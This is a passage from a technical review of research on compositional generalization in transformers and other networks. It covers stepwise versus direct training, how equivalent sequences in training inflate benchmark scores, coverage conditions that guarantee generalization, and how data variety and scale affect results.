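When a network writes down the bridge entity, the name comes back as an ordinary input token, so its internal form is no longer a problem. The network still has to choose what to write. In the function task, the prompt lists every step in order, so the network never has to plan. *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (Khona, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) studies a task that requires planning.

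In one study, researchers trained two-layer transformers to decide whether a path connects a start node to a goal node in a graph with one-way links and no loops. One version learned from examples that list the nodes along a path before the answer, and the other from examples with only the start, the goal and the answer. The stepwise version was more accurate on pairs of nodes absent from training. Its advantage was larger in graphs arranged in layers, where the nodes are further apart.

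When Khona and colleagues trained networks on short paths and tested them on longer ones, the stepwise network's advantage grew as the training paths got shorter. Their explanation is that the stepwise network can join pieces of paths that appeared separately in training. If training included a path from *A* to *C* and another from *C* to *E*, the network can write out the steps to *C* and continue from there. The direct network has to predict whether a path connects *A* to *E* using only the two names.

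Khona and colleagues also worked out the rule that a simplified network with one attention layer uses to choose each step. The network attends to the current node and the goal, adds a vector for each, and picks the next node whose own vector best matches the sum. The researchers wrote this rule as a separate program and tested it on 500 new pairs. It succeeded on 99.8 percent of them, compared with 99.6 percent for the network, and more than three quarters of their paths were identical. The network could therefore navigate long routes with a rule that looks only one step ahead, because each node it writes becomes the starting point for the next step.

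The rule also biases the network toward short paths, because nodes closer to the goal tend to match better. The network's paths were shorter on average than those in the graph. In this task a shorter path is still correct, but Khona and colleagues worry that the same bias could make a language model leave out important steps in its reasoning. Their experiment doesn't test this.

The network made two kinds of error. It stepped along links that don't exist, or it produced paths that ended in the wrong place. It learned to avoid the first kind before the second, which started to become less frequent at around 200 training steps. Knowing which single steps are allowed was evidently easier than choosing steps that lead to the goal.

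In a further experiment, the prompt contained example paths that showed how several smaller graphs connect, and the network had to write out a path through the whole chain. Writing out the steps let it handle graphs in orders that never occurred in training, but only in chains no longer than the longest one in the training data. When the prompt offered two possible chains, the network favoured the one that came first.

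### When hiding the intermediate states helps

So far, showing the network intermediate results has made composition easier. But in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) found a case where hiding them during training worked much better.

Detkov and Thomson's invented worlds have 1,024 states, and each action moves the network from one state to another. The actions obey a rule that the network never sees stated. For example, left and right may be inverses, so if left leads from state 1 to state 2, right must lead from 2 to 1, even if that move never occurs in training. Detkov and Thomson held out 5 percent of the moves and trained networks on short paths through the rest. Every held-out move could be deduced from the rule and the remaining moves.

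In next-state training, the input includes each state along the path, and the network predicts the next one. In what Detkov and Thomson call compositional training, the input contains only the first state and the actions. The targets are still all the states on the path, but the network can't read the earlier ones from the input. In the direct format of Ramesh and colleagues, the intermediate strings are missing from the targets too.

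With paths of only two actions, compositional training gave an average accuracy of 96 percent on the held-out moves for rules about inverses, actions whose order doesn't matter, and actions that equal two others in a row. Next-state training left accuracy at chance for transformers, recurrent networks and state-space networks, although all of them fitted the training moves. Larger networks, more states and longer training didn't help. A likely reason is that a network given the current state needs only a table of single moves. A network that isn't given the state has to track it internally and apply the next action to it, which favours a consistent internal representation of what the actions do.

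These results are compatible with the advantage of written steps because the experiments withhold different things from training. Ramesh and colleagues withhold sequences of functions but not the individual steps, so writing the intermediate strings lets the network solve a new sequence through familiar steps. Detkov and Thomson withhold the steps themselves. The equivalent in the function task would be to remove every case in which the bijection *g* is applied to the symbol 8. The correct output, 7, would still follow from the rest of the table, because a bijection uses each symbol once and only 7 would be left. But there would be no intermediate result to write down, so the network would have to infer the missing entry from its other knowledge. Training that lets it look up each step gives it little practice at such inference.

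Hiding the states also had limits. It failed for rules under which repeating an action three, four or five times returns to the start, and for relations that branched. Accuracy on the reverse relation was 99 percent when each parent had exactly one child, 63 percent when there was a 10 percent chance of a second child, and 3 percent or less when that chance was 75 percent.

Accuracy also fell as moves required more inferences. After training on two-action paths, the network correctly answered 95 percent of the moves that followed directly from the training data, 49 percent of those that depended on another held-out move, and 15 percent of those that required one more inference. Training on four-action paths raised accuracy on the second group to about 95 percent. The network also learned the moves in order of difficulty, and rarely got a move right before it had learned the moves that one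 depended on.

Detkov and Thomson found a similar benefit in pretrained language models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned them on family relations and successions among 512 renamed people, using sentences that either named the person in between ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera") or left her out ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"). Training on the second wording gave 73 percent accuracy on held-out grandparents and 45 percent on held-out inverses, compared with about 1 percent for the first. The grandparent score needs some caution because the sentence about Dana's parent's parent already contains the answer under another name. In the artificial worlds, removing such sentences from the training data cut accuracy from 92 to 50 percent, still far above the zero percent from next-state training.

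## How the design of a test can create or hide compositional generalization

In the direct format, Ramesh and colleagues' transformers could combine a bijection with a permutation but could not chain two bijections. The explanations so far have concerned the network's depth, what its layers store and how long it trains. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi and colleagues argue that the choice of functions and how sequences are split between training and testing can produce such differences by themselves. They examine two properties of a test, composition equivalence and module coverage. Module coverage is how fully the training data show each function in each position and next to every other function.

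### Sequences with a twin in training

Two function sequences *F* and *F*′ are equivalent over a set of inputs if *F*(*x*) = *F*′(*x*) for every input *x* in the set. The simplest way to produce equivalent sequences is to pad them with identity functions. Suppose a test sequence has seven positions and applies *f* and then *g*, with identities in the other five positions. There are 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 such sequences, all equivalent. If a random 80 percent of all sequences go into the training set, the chance that it contains none of the 20 equivalents of a given test sequence is about 0.2²⁰, or one in a hundred trillion. With six functions and one identity, each sequence has only six equivalents, but the chance that all six are missing from the training set is still only about one in 16,000. So nearly every "unseen" sequence in such a test computes a function that the network has already trained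 on through an equivalent sequence.

Pruthi and colleagues built two datasets to measure how much this matters. The first has six random bijections on the 26 letters, applied to strings of six letters. Without identities, no two sequences in it compute the same function, which they checked by comparing outputs on 1,000 random strings. The second has six string functions that resemble ordinary programming operations:

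| Function | Effect |
|---|---|
| Shift | Replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet |
| Sort | Puts the letters in alphabetical order |
| Mode | Returns the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first one in a tie |
| Filter | Keeps only the vowels |
| Concatenate | Appends a second string |
| Union | Lists the distinct letters of two strings |

This dataset contains twins even without padding. For example, mode and sort give the same result in either order. Applying mode to "wjdnkk" gives "k", and sorting that single letter leaves it unchanged. Sorting first gives "djkknw", whose mode is also "k". Other pairs agree only on some inputs. Shift and sort, for instance, give the same result in either order when the string has no "z" to wrap around to "a".

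The networks had only three layers and six attention heads, but a 12-layer version showed similar trends. No sequence repeated a function, so there were 30 sequences of two functions and 720 of six. The researchers trained the networks on 80 percent of the sequences of a given length and tested them only on the rest. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole string was right, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

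On the bijections without identities, direct networks got 0 percent of the unseen sequences right at every length from two to six. With identities added, the same kind of network scored close to 100 percent. Direct networks also did well on the string functions, especially at lengths four to six. Step-by-step networks were close to perfect in all these settings.

A direct network could pass the padded test by skipping the identities and looking up the remaining order of functions in memory. It would have learned that padding makes no difference, but not how to chain functions in a new order. Even this modest generalization took several examples. In the version with six bijections and one identity, the network needed to train on about four or five of the seven equivalent sequences before it could handle the rest. A random 80/20 split provides about that many, since it puts an average of 4.8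 of the six other sequences equivalent to a test sequence in the training set.

The failure on bijections is also relevant to the earlier suggestion that Ramesh and colleagues' direct networks may have memorized because their weight decay was too weak. Pruthi and colleagues used a hundred times as much weight decay as Ramesh and colleagues, the same amount Wang and colleagues used in their two-hop experiments, and still got zero. However, they trained for only about 20,000 to 40,000 steps, and Wang and colleagues' network needed far longer than that to generalize.

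### How strict the strictest split is

For the string functions, the researchers had to estimate which sequences were equivalent. They ran all 720 orders of the six functions on 1,000 inputs, linked any two sequences whose outputs matched on more than 1 percent of the inputs, and treated each connected group as an equivalence class, which gave 14 classes. They then divided whole classes between training and test, so that no test sequence shared a class with a training sequence. To reintroduce this overlap, they swapped about half the members of a test class with members of a training class.

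In one set of runs, accuracy was 0.4 percent with no shared classes, 10 percent with half the equivalences shared, 45 percent with 70 percent shared, and 78 percent with all shared. If the network had scored 78 percent on shared classes and zero on all others, sharing half the equivalences should have produced about 39 percent accuracy. Small classes, which leave few related items to learn from, may explain some of the gap between 39 and 10 percent.

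The 1 percent threshold is very low, and the researchers repeated the test with higher ones:

| Matching outputs needed to count as equivalent | Accuracy with no shared classes | Accuracy with all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

At the 95 percent threshold, a network with supposedly no equivalent sequences in training still gets 84 percent right. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to partial equivalences that the high threshold misses, and the table is consistent with their explanation. In the middle column, no test sequence matches any training sequence on more than the stated share of inputs. A network that treated each test sequence as the training sequence it matched best could therefore score at most 25 percent in the second row, 50 percent in the third, and so on. Measured accuracy stays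 below this limit in every row but the first, where accuracy is 4 percent and the limit is 1 percent. That excess is probably noise, since the runs described above scored 0.4 percent with apparently the same settings. The network could therefore have reached all of these scores without composing anything.

It is harder to say what the strictest split removes, because it can count unrelated functions as equivalent. Several functions leave so little output that their results can match by chance. Two unrelated functions that each return one random letter would agree on about 4 percent of inputs, which is enough to count as equivalent. Filtering a single letter usually leaves a blank, and blanks match each other. The grouping also works through chains, so two sequences that never agree can share a class if each agrees a little with a third.

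The resulting classes partly reflect how a sequence ends. In one class shown in the paper, most sequences end with union or concatenate followed by shift, and in another they end with union followed by concatenate. Holding out such a class removes both an overall function and an ending from training. The strict split therefore probably changes module coverage too, so we can't attribute the drop to 4 percent solely to the lack of equivalent sequences in training. Running step-by-step networks on the same split would help separate these two effects, because missing endings would hurt their performance but they should not need an equivalent sequence.

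The experiment is cleaner for the bijections with one identity because their equivalences are exact and need no threshold. The 5,040 sequences form 720 classes of seven. (The paper gives 620 at one point, but its division into 576 and 144 adds up to 720.) Accuracy again rose with the share of classes that appeared in both training and test.

### Whether equivalence explains the earlier results

Pruthi and colleagues apply their account to the direct-format results of Ramesh and colleagues, where accuracy on five bijections was limited but not close to zero. They suggest this happened because the average included sequences from the training set and because the identity padding accidentally introduced equivalences.

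The suggestion about padding does not fit that experiment. Each of the five positions had its own four functions, so a function's name determined its position. Two different sequences therefore always leave different lists of functions once the identities are removed. Padding would let different sequences leave the same list in Ramesh and colleagues' other design, which uses the same four functions at every position, but they tested that design in the step-by-step format.

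The scoring method alone is enough to explain the network's average accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues measured the share of correct symbols, averaged over all 3,125 sequences, including those used in training. Guessing gets 10 percent of symbols right, so a network that had memorized 2,000 sequences and guessed on the other 1,125 would average about 68 percent. For two bijections, with 500 of 625 pairs in training, the same calculation gives 82 percent. Ramesh and colleagues correctly concluded that the network had failed on new sequences, but a reader who saw only the averages could easily mistake them for partial generalization.

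Direct networks' success with a bijection and a permutation is a bigger problem for the equivalence account. The direct network trained on 250 of the 625 pairs and generalized to the rest, yet no two of the 625 compute the same function. Even the most similar pairs, which share a bijection and have permutations that differ by one swap, agree on only a tenth of strings, those where the two swapped symbols are equal. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that direct models fail on compositions that produce new overall functions, but composing a bijection with a permutation is an exception. Both sets of results would fit a narrower claim, that direct networks struggle with a new overall function when one step has to work on the result of another. Replacing and rearranging symbols does not require this.

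Even with that exception, the paper's main recommendation is sound. Pruthi and colleagues propose a functional definition of an unseen composition, which requires it to compute something that no training sequence computes. Most benchmarks use a syntactic definition, which requires only that the exact sequence of functions was absent from training. Under the syntactic definition, padding alone can raise a score from 0 to nearly 100.

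### Equivalence in pretrained models

The researchers repeated the string-function experiment with Gemma-3-1B, a small pretrained language model, which they fine-tuned for five epochs. Its accuracy also rose with the share of equivalence classes common to training and test, so the effect isn't limited to networks trained from scratch.

They then fine-tuned Llama3-8B to predict the output of Python programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark with several solutions to each problem that compute the same function in different ways. They chose nine problems with six solutions each and moved four solutions per problem into the fine-tuning data, for zero, five or all nine problems, keeping the total size of the data constant. Accuracy rose substantially on problems whose other solutions the model had trained on, and only slightly on the rest. Replacing the function names with random strings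 did not change this pattern, so the model was not simply linking names to answers. A few problems improved even when none of their solutions were in the fine-tuning data, perhaps because a similar program appeared there under another name.

This is good evidence that familiar problems inflate scores, but weaker evidence about composition. Two solutions to a coding problem can share much of their code, so practice on one may help with the other. The researchers acknowledge that they could not control the length, order or structure of these programs, and don't claim that equivalence is the only cause.

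A pretrained model may also have already seen the test combinations, and no way of splitting the fine-tuning data can rule this out. In *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) therefore don't split the data. They show a language model all 16 examples of an invented task, in which each letter of a four-letter string determines four cells of a 4 × 4 grid, and ask for a Python program that reproduces them. A correct program can use this structure, with a short table that links each letter to its cells, or ignore it and list all 16 examples. The score runs from 100 for the short table to 0 for the full list, with a penalty for errors.

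When each letter controlled one row, o3-mini scored 96. When each letter controlled four randomly placed cells, it scored less than 1 because it mostly copied the examples into its programs, even though those programs averaged only 0.07 errors in 16 examples. A test of outputs would have rated the two cases almost equally. The task is equally compositional in both, so whether the model found the structure depended on the layout. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method also measures whether a model can state a rule, which may differ from being able to apply it.

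### Functions in unfamiliar places

Module coverage concerns a difference between training and test that can remain even when every test sequence computes something new. Let *qⱼ*(*i*) be the share of training sequences with function *i* in position *j*, and *pⱼ*(*i*) the corresponding share of test sequences. For sequences of length *k*, the position-wise shift is

*D*_pos = (1/*k*) Σⱼ Σᵢ *pⱼ*(*i*) log(*pⱼ*(*i*)/*qⱼ*(*i*))

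The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. It is zero if the two agree and grows as functions appear more often in test positions where they were rare in training. The sum is infinite if a function appears in a test position where it never appeared in training, as the displaced functions did for the networks that Ramesh and colleagues trained only on in-order sequences. A second measure, *D*_pair, applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring functions.

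Changing the number of functions changes coverage too, even if a test pads every sequence to the same length. Suppose a network trains on sequences of six functions and one identity, with all arrangements equally common. Each position then holds the identity in one seventh of the sequences. In a test with five functions and two identities, *D*_pos is about 0.07 (using natural logarithms). With two functions and five identities, it is about 0.84. The distribution of adjacent pairs changes more sharply, because every test sequence with five identities has at least two in a row and the training sequences never do. These test sequences therefore require an unfamiliar skill, copying a string and then copying it again, even though they look easier because they apply fewer functions.

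This helps to explain why step-by-step networks, which were nearly perfect at the length they had trained on, did well in other tests only when the number of functions was similar. Pruthi and colleagues also varied coverage directly by making three of the six functions at each position more likely in training and the other three more likely in the test. At the strongest setting, the favoured functions had 220 times the sampling weight of the others. Accuracy fell steadily as *D*_pos rose, for both formats and both datasets. On the bijections, changes in neighbouring pairs did little harm until some pairs disappeared from training entirely.

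Strong biases also made the training data less varied, because the program drew the favoured sequences repeatedly. The number of different sequences in a sample of 360 fell to 50. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained other networks on equally few sequences without bias. Bias caused nearly all the damage for the bijections, while bias and reduced variety both contributed for the string functions.

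Results also depended on how the transformer encoded positions. Absolute encoding adds a learned vector for each position to the token there, while relative encoding gives attention the distance between two tokens. Step-by-step networks with absolute encoding were more sensitive to changes in position, particularly on the bijections. In the direct format, networks with absolute encoding also stopped improving once about half the identity-based classes were shared, mostly because they failed on test sequences that began with an identity. A test can therefore contain a twin for every sequence and still produce a low score if the twins put the functions in the wrong positions.

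*D*_pos does not capture everything about position. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, used commands such as "run twice and jump", adapted from SCAN. For each conjunction, they kept one verb out of one of the two slots during training, then tested the networks only on commands with that verb in that slot. A divergence computed for that slot would be infinite in all their experiments, yet accuracy rose with the variety of verbs in the other slot. They measured this variety by entropy, which ranged from 0 bits when the other slot always held the same verb to 3 bits when it held all eight equally often. The networks could therefore learn something useful about a verb in a slot where they had never seen it from the verbs in other positions.

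### Scoring the answers

How well a network appears to generalize can depend on whether the score counts whole answers or single symbols, as in the dispute over emergent abilities. A network that gets 40 percent of symbols right, with independent errors, gets only 0.4 percent of six-symbol strings entirely right, which looks like complete failure. Exact match, which counts only whole answers, gives almost no credit for guessing, but it can hide partial progress. Reporting both scores, along with the scores expected from guessing, avoids hiding partial progress or mistaking guesses for ability.

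In the step-by-step format, an experimenter can also check the intermediate strings. On the string functions, networks often gave the right final answer after at least one wrong step. On the bijections, the share of correct final answers exactly equaled the share of answers with every step correct. Pruthi and colleagues interpret this difference as shortcut learning, encouraged by equivalences at the intermediate stages. A more ordinary explanation is that some string functions may remove earlier errors. If the network writes the letters of a string in the wrong order and the next function is sort, the error disappears, whereas a bijection always passes an error on. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could replace one of the network's intermediate strings with a different one and check whether the final answer changes to match.

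Image tests are also limited by the accuracy of the probes that score them, as in the CelebA experiment of Okawa and colleagues. Adding concepts lowers the highest score a model can get. If five probes are each 95 percent accurate and their errors are independent, only 77 percent of perfect images would pass all five. In a formal language, a sentence can be checked against the grammar, so the score has no such error.

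Scores also vary with the random seed, and more so on new combinations than on familiar ones. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs five times each on SCAN and on a smaller task called Colors. Accuracy differed widely between runs on both tasks, but less so when the training data included more basic commands. A single run is therefore least reliable when the training data include few basic commands, which is when researchers most want to know whether a network can generalize. Scores also vary between random splits of the data, and repeating seeds on one split misses this variation.

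### How far the test lies from the training data

Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) make the distance between training and test data an explicit setting in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*. Their compositional similarity index, *c*, is the smallest number of attribute values that any test image may share with its closest training image. They compare *c* to the concept distance of Okawa and colleagues, which counts differing values instead of shared ones.

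One way to create a test is to mark certain values of each attribute and remove from training every combination with more than *c* marked values. If small, blue and triangle are the marked values in the cube of Okawa and colleagues, *c* = 1 leaves exactly the four classes that they used for training. With *c* = 2, only the small blue triangle is missing. This test is much easier because the training data include small red triangles, so a network that had learned "small triangle" as a single unit could pass by changing its colour, without separating size from shape.

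Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 image-recognition networks on six datasets, varying *c* while keeping the amount and variety of training data fixed. Nearly all the networks recognized familiar combinations perfectly, and none did well on attribute values that were absent from training. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose with *c*. On two of the datasets, most networks scored about 100 percent when test images shared at least two values with a training image, but did poorly when some shared only one. Earlier studies had used both kinds of test under the same name, so their conclusions about whether networks compose were not directly comparable. These networks recognize images instead of generating them, and each configuration had only three seeds, but the pattern held across very different architectures.

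The newer procedure needs one training run for each network, while the older approach of withholding one pair of attributes at a time needs many. The single-run test gave scores 11.6 percent lower on average, partly because it removed more of the training data, but both tests ranked the types of network in much the same way, so either can be used to compare architectures. Neither score is very informative about how well a single network composes unless it comes with a description of the split.

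Even a random split can include test cases that the training data barely support. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies a fixed task with three input tokens, in which one random table combines the first two and another combines the result with the third. Suppose the training data show the pairs (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) with one or more of the same third tokens, and the two pairs give the same final answer each time. A network could then treat the pairs as interchangeable and use training examples of one to answer test cases with the other. This equivalence is between parts of an input, whereas Pruthi and colleagues compare whole sequences of functions.

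Chang and colleagues counted how many shared contexts supported each such substitution. With 50 tokens and 5,000 training examples, every case in the ordinary test could be reached through substitutions with at least one supporting context, but that was not enough in practice. In a network trained on 10,000 examples, accuracy rose much sooner on cases with several supporting contexts than on those with few, and it stayed at chance on cases that no substitution could reach. All the ordinary test cases used familiar steps in new combinations, so a single average would have hidden the difference between well-supported and poorly supported cases.

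## How varied the training combinations must be

More training examples help a network handle new combinations only if they contain information that the earlier ones lacked. In a simple invented case, four functions, *f*, *g*, *h* and *j*, each add a number to a total that starts at 0, and the number depends on whether the function comes first or second.

| Function | Adds in position 1 | Adds in position 2 |
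|---|---|---|
| *f* | 1 | 2 |
| *g* | 3 | 5 |
| *h* | 4 | 1 |
| *j* | 2 | 6 |

There are 16 sequences of two functions. For some of them, a learner sees the names of the two functions and the final total. It never sees the table, and it has to predict the totals for the other sequences.

If training leaves out all four sequences with *g* in second position, the learner can't recover the 5, because the other 12 totals would be the same whatever number stood in that cell. Leaving out only *g* then *h* does much less harm. The learner can take the total for *g* then *f* (5), subtract the total for *f* then *f* (3) and add the total for *f* then *h* (2), which gives the correct 4. This works because the effects of the two functions are added together. If the second function could do something different after each first function, any total for *g* then *h* would be consistent with the other totals.

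Filling every cell is not always enough. Suppose training combines *f* and *g* only with each other or themselves, and does the same with *h* and *j*. Lowering the first-position numbers for *f* and *g* by 1 and raising their second-position numbers by 1 leaves all eight training totals unchanged, but changes the total for *f* then *h* from 2 to 1. Adding one sequence that links the two groups determines all eight mixed totals. Seven well-chosen sequences can determine all 16 totals.

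If the learner also sees the total after the first function, it can read each number directly. Four sequences are then enough, as long as each function appears once in each position, and it no longer matters which functions appear together. A function that never appears in one of the positions is still a problem.

### Conditions that guarantee generalization

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, work out such requirements for images of two coloured shapes, one of which can cover the other. They write the process that generates the data as

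*f*(*z*) = *C*(*φ*₁(*z*₁), …, *φ_K*(*z_K*))

Each component function *φₖ* turns the description *zₖ* of one shape into a picture, and the composition function *C* lays the pictures over each other. The training data have compositional support if every component takes all the values in training that it takes in the test. This corresponds to filling every cell of the table. The data must also have sufficient support, meaning that the other components vary enough to reveal each component fully. If the front shape always hides the same corner of the back shape, no training image shows what that corner looks like.

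Under these conditions, a model that fits the training distribution exactly is also right on every new combination. The proof assumes that the functions are smooth, that the model's components match the true ones at one starting point, and that the model has the correct *C* built in. The last assumption is the most demanding. Wiedemer and colleagues consider it roughly true for objects in a scene, but not for language, where a model would have to learn how the parts combine.

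In their experiments, networks drew 64 by 64 pixel images from the exact position, shape, size and colour of both objects. In each training image, at least one object had a standard appearance. The researchers scored the drawings by *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always drawing the average image. A network with *C* built in scored 0.957 on familiar kinds of image and 0.951 over the whole range of combinations. An ordinary network of about the same size scored 0.948 on familiar kinds but −0.50 over the whole range. It had enough capacity, since it reached 0.931 when trained on random images from the whole range. The same training data can therefore be varied enough for one network and not for another.

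Breaking the conditions lowered the scores of the network with *C* built in. When training left out a range of horizontal positions for one object, the overall score fell to 0.895, and the errors were concentrated in that range. When the two objects always resembled each other so closely that one hid part of the other, it fell to 0.589. But a version that handled transparency scored 0.979 even though it violated sufficient support, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

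*Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) adds the requirement that the groups be linked. Its tasks come from a "teacher" network with *M* modules, each a table of weights. Each task uses a weighted sum of a few modules as the first layer of a small network. A "student" network receives the teacher's inputs and outputs, but not the modules.

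In an example with six modules, the student network trains on tasks that combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, or 5 and 6. This covers every module, but the student probably can't combine 1 and 6. The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so the student may store modules 1 to 3 with the units in one order and modules 4 to 6 with the units in another. The mismatch only matters when a task combines modules from both groups. Adding tasks that combine 3 and 4 forces the student to use one order for all six modules. Schug and colleagues call this condition connected support, which means that any training combination can be linked to any other through a chain of training combinations, each sharing a module with the next.

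Their theorem assumes that the training tasks have compositional and connected support, the inputs cover the whole input space, each task has unlimited examples, and the student reaches zero training error, along with some technical conditions. The student must also have exactly as many modules and hidden units as the teacher, since a student with a spare module for every training task could store each task separately. In the example, three random tasks from each of the five pairs, 15 in all, would be enough. The number of tasks needed grows linearly with the number of modules, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

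Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, prove guarantees for restricted versions of several architectures, including transformers and recurrent networks. They limit the network's capacity, for instance through the number of transformer blocks or the size of a recurrent network's hidden state, but don't give it the correct composition function. They also assume that the network can represent the true function, that it has infinite data and that training finds the lowest possible average error.

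Ahuja and Mansouri's diversity condition concerns which values the training sequences contain at each position and how these values occur together. In their example, a network learns to multiply two numbers between 0 and 1 but trains only on pairs with |*x*₁ − ½| + |*x*₂ − ½| ≤ ½, which form a diamond covering half of the square of possible pairs. Each number still takes every value from 0 to 1 somewhere in the diamond, and the network is tested on the whole square. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) lists a further assumption, that the training region is "regular closed", which for continuous values excludes stray points and thin lines. It proposes a more general condition, under which the network's structure must match the task and its internal representations must be unambiguous and minimal. It interprets Ahuja and Mansouri as meeting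 the first requirement through the choice of architecture and the second through varied data and limited capacity.

The guarantees from Wiedemer and colleagues and from Ahuja and Mansouri cover only tests in which each component or position takes values it also took in training. They therefore don't cover the failures that Ramesh and colleagues found when networks trained on in-order compositions were tested with functions in new positions.

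### From *D* tasks to *D*ᵀ

The linear count of Schug and colleagues raises the question of how few tasks a transformer needs in practice. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, consider tasks with *T* steps and *D* possible operations at each step, which makes *D*ᵀ tasks. They prove that a suitable learner can handle all of them after training on

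*n* ≥ *D* ln(100*DT*)

tasks drawn evenly at random. Given enough demonstrations of a new task, this learner identifies every step with a probability of at least 98 percent. The theorem assumes unlimited examples of each training task, demonstrations that include every intermediate result, and operations that produce detectably different outputs.

The formula, like Ramesh and colleagues' estimate, is a case of the coupon collector's problem, applied to a table with *D* operations and *T* positions. The chance that *n* random tasks all miss a given cell is (1 − 1/*D*)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−*n*/*D*). There are *DT* cells, so the chance that at least one stays empty is below *DT*e^(−*n*/*D*). Setting this bound to 1 percent gives the number of tasks in the theorem. Pairs don't enter the calculation, because the intermediate results reveal each operation separately.

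The in-order function sequences of Ramesh and colleagues have five choices at each of five positions. For these, the formula gives 39 sequences, which agrees with the few dozen that were enough in their experiment. The formula fits their out-of-order experiment less well, because 100 sequences should have filled nearly every cell but were far from enough.

Abedsoltan and colleagues tested the theorem with parity functions. A parity function has *k* secret positions in a string of *d* bits and returns 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones. The prompt contains several strings with their answers, and the network has to infer the secret positions and then answer for a new string. In the step-by-step version, it writes the first secret bit, then the parity of the first two secret bits, and so on. With secret positions 1, 2 and 4, the string 01000 gives 0, 1, 1.

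With ten bits and two secret positions, there are 45 possible tasks. Without written steps, the transformer did only slightly better than chance on unseen tasks, no matter how many other tasks it had trained on. With written steps and enough training tasks, it was almost perfect. The researchers then used 15 bits and between three and seven secret positions. Training on about 122 tasks gave over 95 percent accuracy on unseen tasks for each number of secret positions, although the number of possible tasks rose from 455 with three positions to 6,435 with seven.

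Their explanation is that the direct format turns the whole parity function into one step with thousands of alternatives that share no parts. The formula then requires more tasks than exist. But the theorem only gives a number of tasks that is enough for one idealized learner, so it doesn't imply that a transformer must fail without written steps.

They also chose the training tasks unevenly, using ten bits and three secret positions:

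| Tasks left out of training | Accuracy on those tasks |
|---|---|
| Second secret position is 5 | 45.6% |
| Secret positions include both 4 and 6 | 96.2% |

The first result is no better than guessing, even though the network had seen 5 as the first or third secret position. If the secret positions always appear in increasing order, as in the paper's examples, training left out only 20 of the 120 tasks in the first case and 8 in the second. The network failed when a cell was empty, but a missing pair did almost no harm, as expected from the small table for written steps.

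The approach also extended to other tasks. In arithmetic, where each step either adds or multiplies, a few hundred training tasks were enough for a family of more than 33 million. In chains of word translations between languages, the required number of tasks grew in proportion to the chain's length rather than to its logarithm. The researchers suggest this happens because small errors accumulate along the chain, an effect not covered by their theorem, which assumes unlimited examples.

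### When more data and larger networks help

Schug and colleagues found that modular networks could compose in their experiments, while ordinary networks could not. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) shows that ordinary networks can also succeed on such tasks with enough data and capacity. Its problem was easier in one respect, because the network received a description of each task along with the input, whereas the student network in the earlier work had to infer the task from examples.

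The researchers increased the number of modules, or the number of modules per task, while withholding a fixed share of the combinations from training. Scores on the withheld tasks rose as the total number of tasks grew. The number of training tasks needed for an *R*² above 0.95 also rose, but more slowly than the total. Larger networks also did better if they had enough data. With 16 modules and up to three per task, networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 for all six ways of describing a task, including sentences and worked examples.

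Generalization still depended on the choice of training tasks. It fell when some modules were left out entirely, and when two groups of modules were never combined. Making a few modules unusually common did no harm, but making a few unusually rare noticeably reduced it. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can memorize the few tasks that contain a rare module without learning the module. They also extend the argument for connected support to any kind of student, because different teachers can produce identical training data when the groups are never linked.

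They prove that a network can approximate the whole family with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules. It is an open question whether training must find this solution. The July 2025 version had the bolder title *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, and the "can" in the later title fits the evidence better. The tasks are also favourable because their modules combine by addition, so no module needs another's output. Success on them doesn't show that a larger network could chain two bijections in a single pass.

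"More data" in these experiments also means more variety. When the family grows and the withheld share stays the same, each module appears in training with more partners. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned commands made up of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always training on one third of the combinations. They carried out 85.1 percent of the unseen commands with 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, but 29 percent with 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns. The share of combinations in training is therefore a poor guide by itself to performance on unseen ones. On average, each verb appeared in ten different training commands in the large vocabulary and in four in the small one.

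In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separately varied the amount of data, the diversity of concepts and the coverage of their combinations for vision models. They conclude that diversity drives compositional generalization, rather than the amount of data.

### How the required data grow when the tables are random

In the task with two random tables, Chang and colleagues also worked out how the required data grow with the number of tokens, *n*. There are *n*³ possible inputs. They prove that a learner that substitutes one pair of tokens for another after *k* shared contexts needs about *n*ᶜ training examples, where

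*c* = 2.5 − 0.5/*k*

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the exponent is 2 for a learner that requires one shared context, 2.25 for one that requires two, and approaches 2.5 as the required number grows. The measured exponent was 2.26. At that rate, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the required data by about 4.8 but the number of possible inputs by 8, so the network needs a smaller share of the possible inputs as the number of tokens grows. A task with three steps had a higher exponent, 2.58.

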